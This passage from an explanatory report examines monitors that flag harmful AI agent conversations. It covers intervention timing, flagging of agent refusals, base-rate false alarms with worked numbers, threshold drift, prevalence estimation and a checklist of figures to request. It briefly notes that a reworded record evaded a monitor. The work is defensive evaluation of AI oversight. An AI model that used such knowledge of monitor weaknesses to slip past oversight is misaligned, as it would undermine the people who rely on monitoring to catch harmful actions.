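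Fixed patterns do badly here because they match commands that appear in both honest and dishonest work. GPT-4.1-mini's score is much higher than the scores on split tasks, but the comparison isn't fair because each of these records contains a specific step that breaks the rules, while a split task can become harmful gradually.

The early intervention rate also leaves out missed cases. A monitor that detected one attack in a hundred, and flagged it promptly, would score 100%. Multiplying the rate by recall corrects this, and gives about 85% for GPT-4.1-mini and 20% for the fixed patterns. The interval score already counts every harmful case.

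### When the agent refuses

An agent may decline a harmful task without the monitor's help. To see what monitors do then, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to E, up to O and up to a point between them, and had Gemma write a refusal at each point. In the version that stops at E, the agent prepares but declines at the first harmful step, so it never does anything harmful.

With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals on most models. Monitors that rated the conversation's intent flagged 82% to 99% of them on the nine models with a usable threshold.

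The monitors that judged actions rarely flagged the refusal itself. They had already flagged the preparation, as in the harmful originals. When the agent refused only at O, the Gemma version flagged 83% of conversations instead of 47%, but the extra flags were justified because they fell on harmful steps the agent had already taken.

Whether it is a mistake to flag an immediate refusal depends on the monitor's purpose. The user did ask for something harmful, and an operator looking for malicious users may want to know. But if the monitor is there to stop harmful actions, these flags take up reviewers' time with conversations in which the agent has already refused.

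### False alarms when harm is rare

Half the cases in a benchmark may be harmful, but on a real service the share is usually tiny. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 95% recall catches 95 of the harmful ones, and the number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are correct |
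|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The last column follows from

share of correct alarms = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of conversations that are harmful. At five minutes per alarm, people would need more than 8,000 hours to review the alarms in the first row and about 90 hours for those in the third. The table is optimistic because it keeps recall at 95%, although a stricter threshold usually lowers it.

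Monitors look much better in tests where a larger share of the cases are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* assumes that 8% of cases are harmful and sets a standard it calls lenient. A monitor should catch at least 75% of the harmful cases, and at least 70% of its alarms should be correct. No model met both conditions. The closest, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, caught 73%, and 89% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 0.8% of the harmless cases. If only 1 case in 10,000 were harmful, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

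Small errors in setting the threshold also matter. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive 750. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, thresholds meant to give a rate of 10% produced rates from 1.3% to 13.0% on new split-task conversations.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes many harmless cases. Even if a monitor had raised no false alarms on the 525 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be almost 0.6%, by the same calculation as for level generators.

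Anthropic's newer filter had a rate of 0.05% on real traffic, which shows that low rates are possible, at least for a narrow subject. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running the filter alongside the live service, while *Constitutional Classifiers* had tested the original system on a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

The share of harmful conversations is hard to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when a language model labels a random sample and violations are rare, its false positives dominate the result. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a model with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would label about 11 in 10,000 as harmful.

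The service can correct for this with

p = (measured share − f) / (r − f),

but only if it knows f very precisely. If f is really 0.11% and the service assumes 0.1%, the corrected estimate is about twice the truth. It is safer to have people check every conversation in the sample that the model labels harmful.

### Figures to ask for

Anyone who claims to have a working filter should be able to supply the figures below. The right-hand column gives the answers for the Gemma monitor that rates the agent's latest action on split tasks:

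| Figure to ask for | Example |
|---|---|
| What the filter receives | The whole conversation up to the agent's current message |
| Recall and false positive rate at one threshold, fixed before the test | 96.0% and 13.0% |
| Share of harmful cases flagged too early, in time, too late and never | 74.0%, 21.4%, 0.6% and 4.0% |
| Number of harmless cases, and how closely they resemble the harmful ones | 525, with a similar structure but different requests |
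| Share of immediate refusals flagged | 47%, with the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate |
| Result against attackers who try to evade it | 1 of 40 reworded records got past it, but the agent's actions couldn't change |
| False alarms per day on real traffic | Not measured |

A company can measure the last figure by running the filter for a few weeks without blocking anything, as Roblox did with its scene system, and having people review the flags. The company will learn little about recall from this trial, because attacks are too rare to turn up in a modest sample of unflagged conversations. It should therefore also stage its own attacks during the trial and count how many the filter catches before they cause harm.
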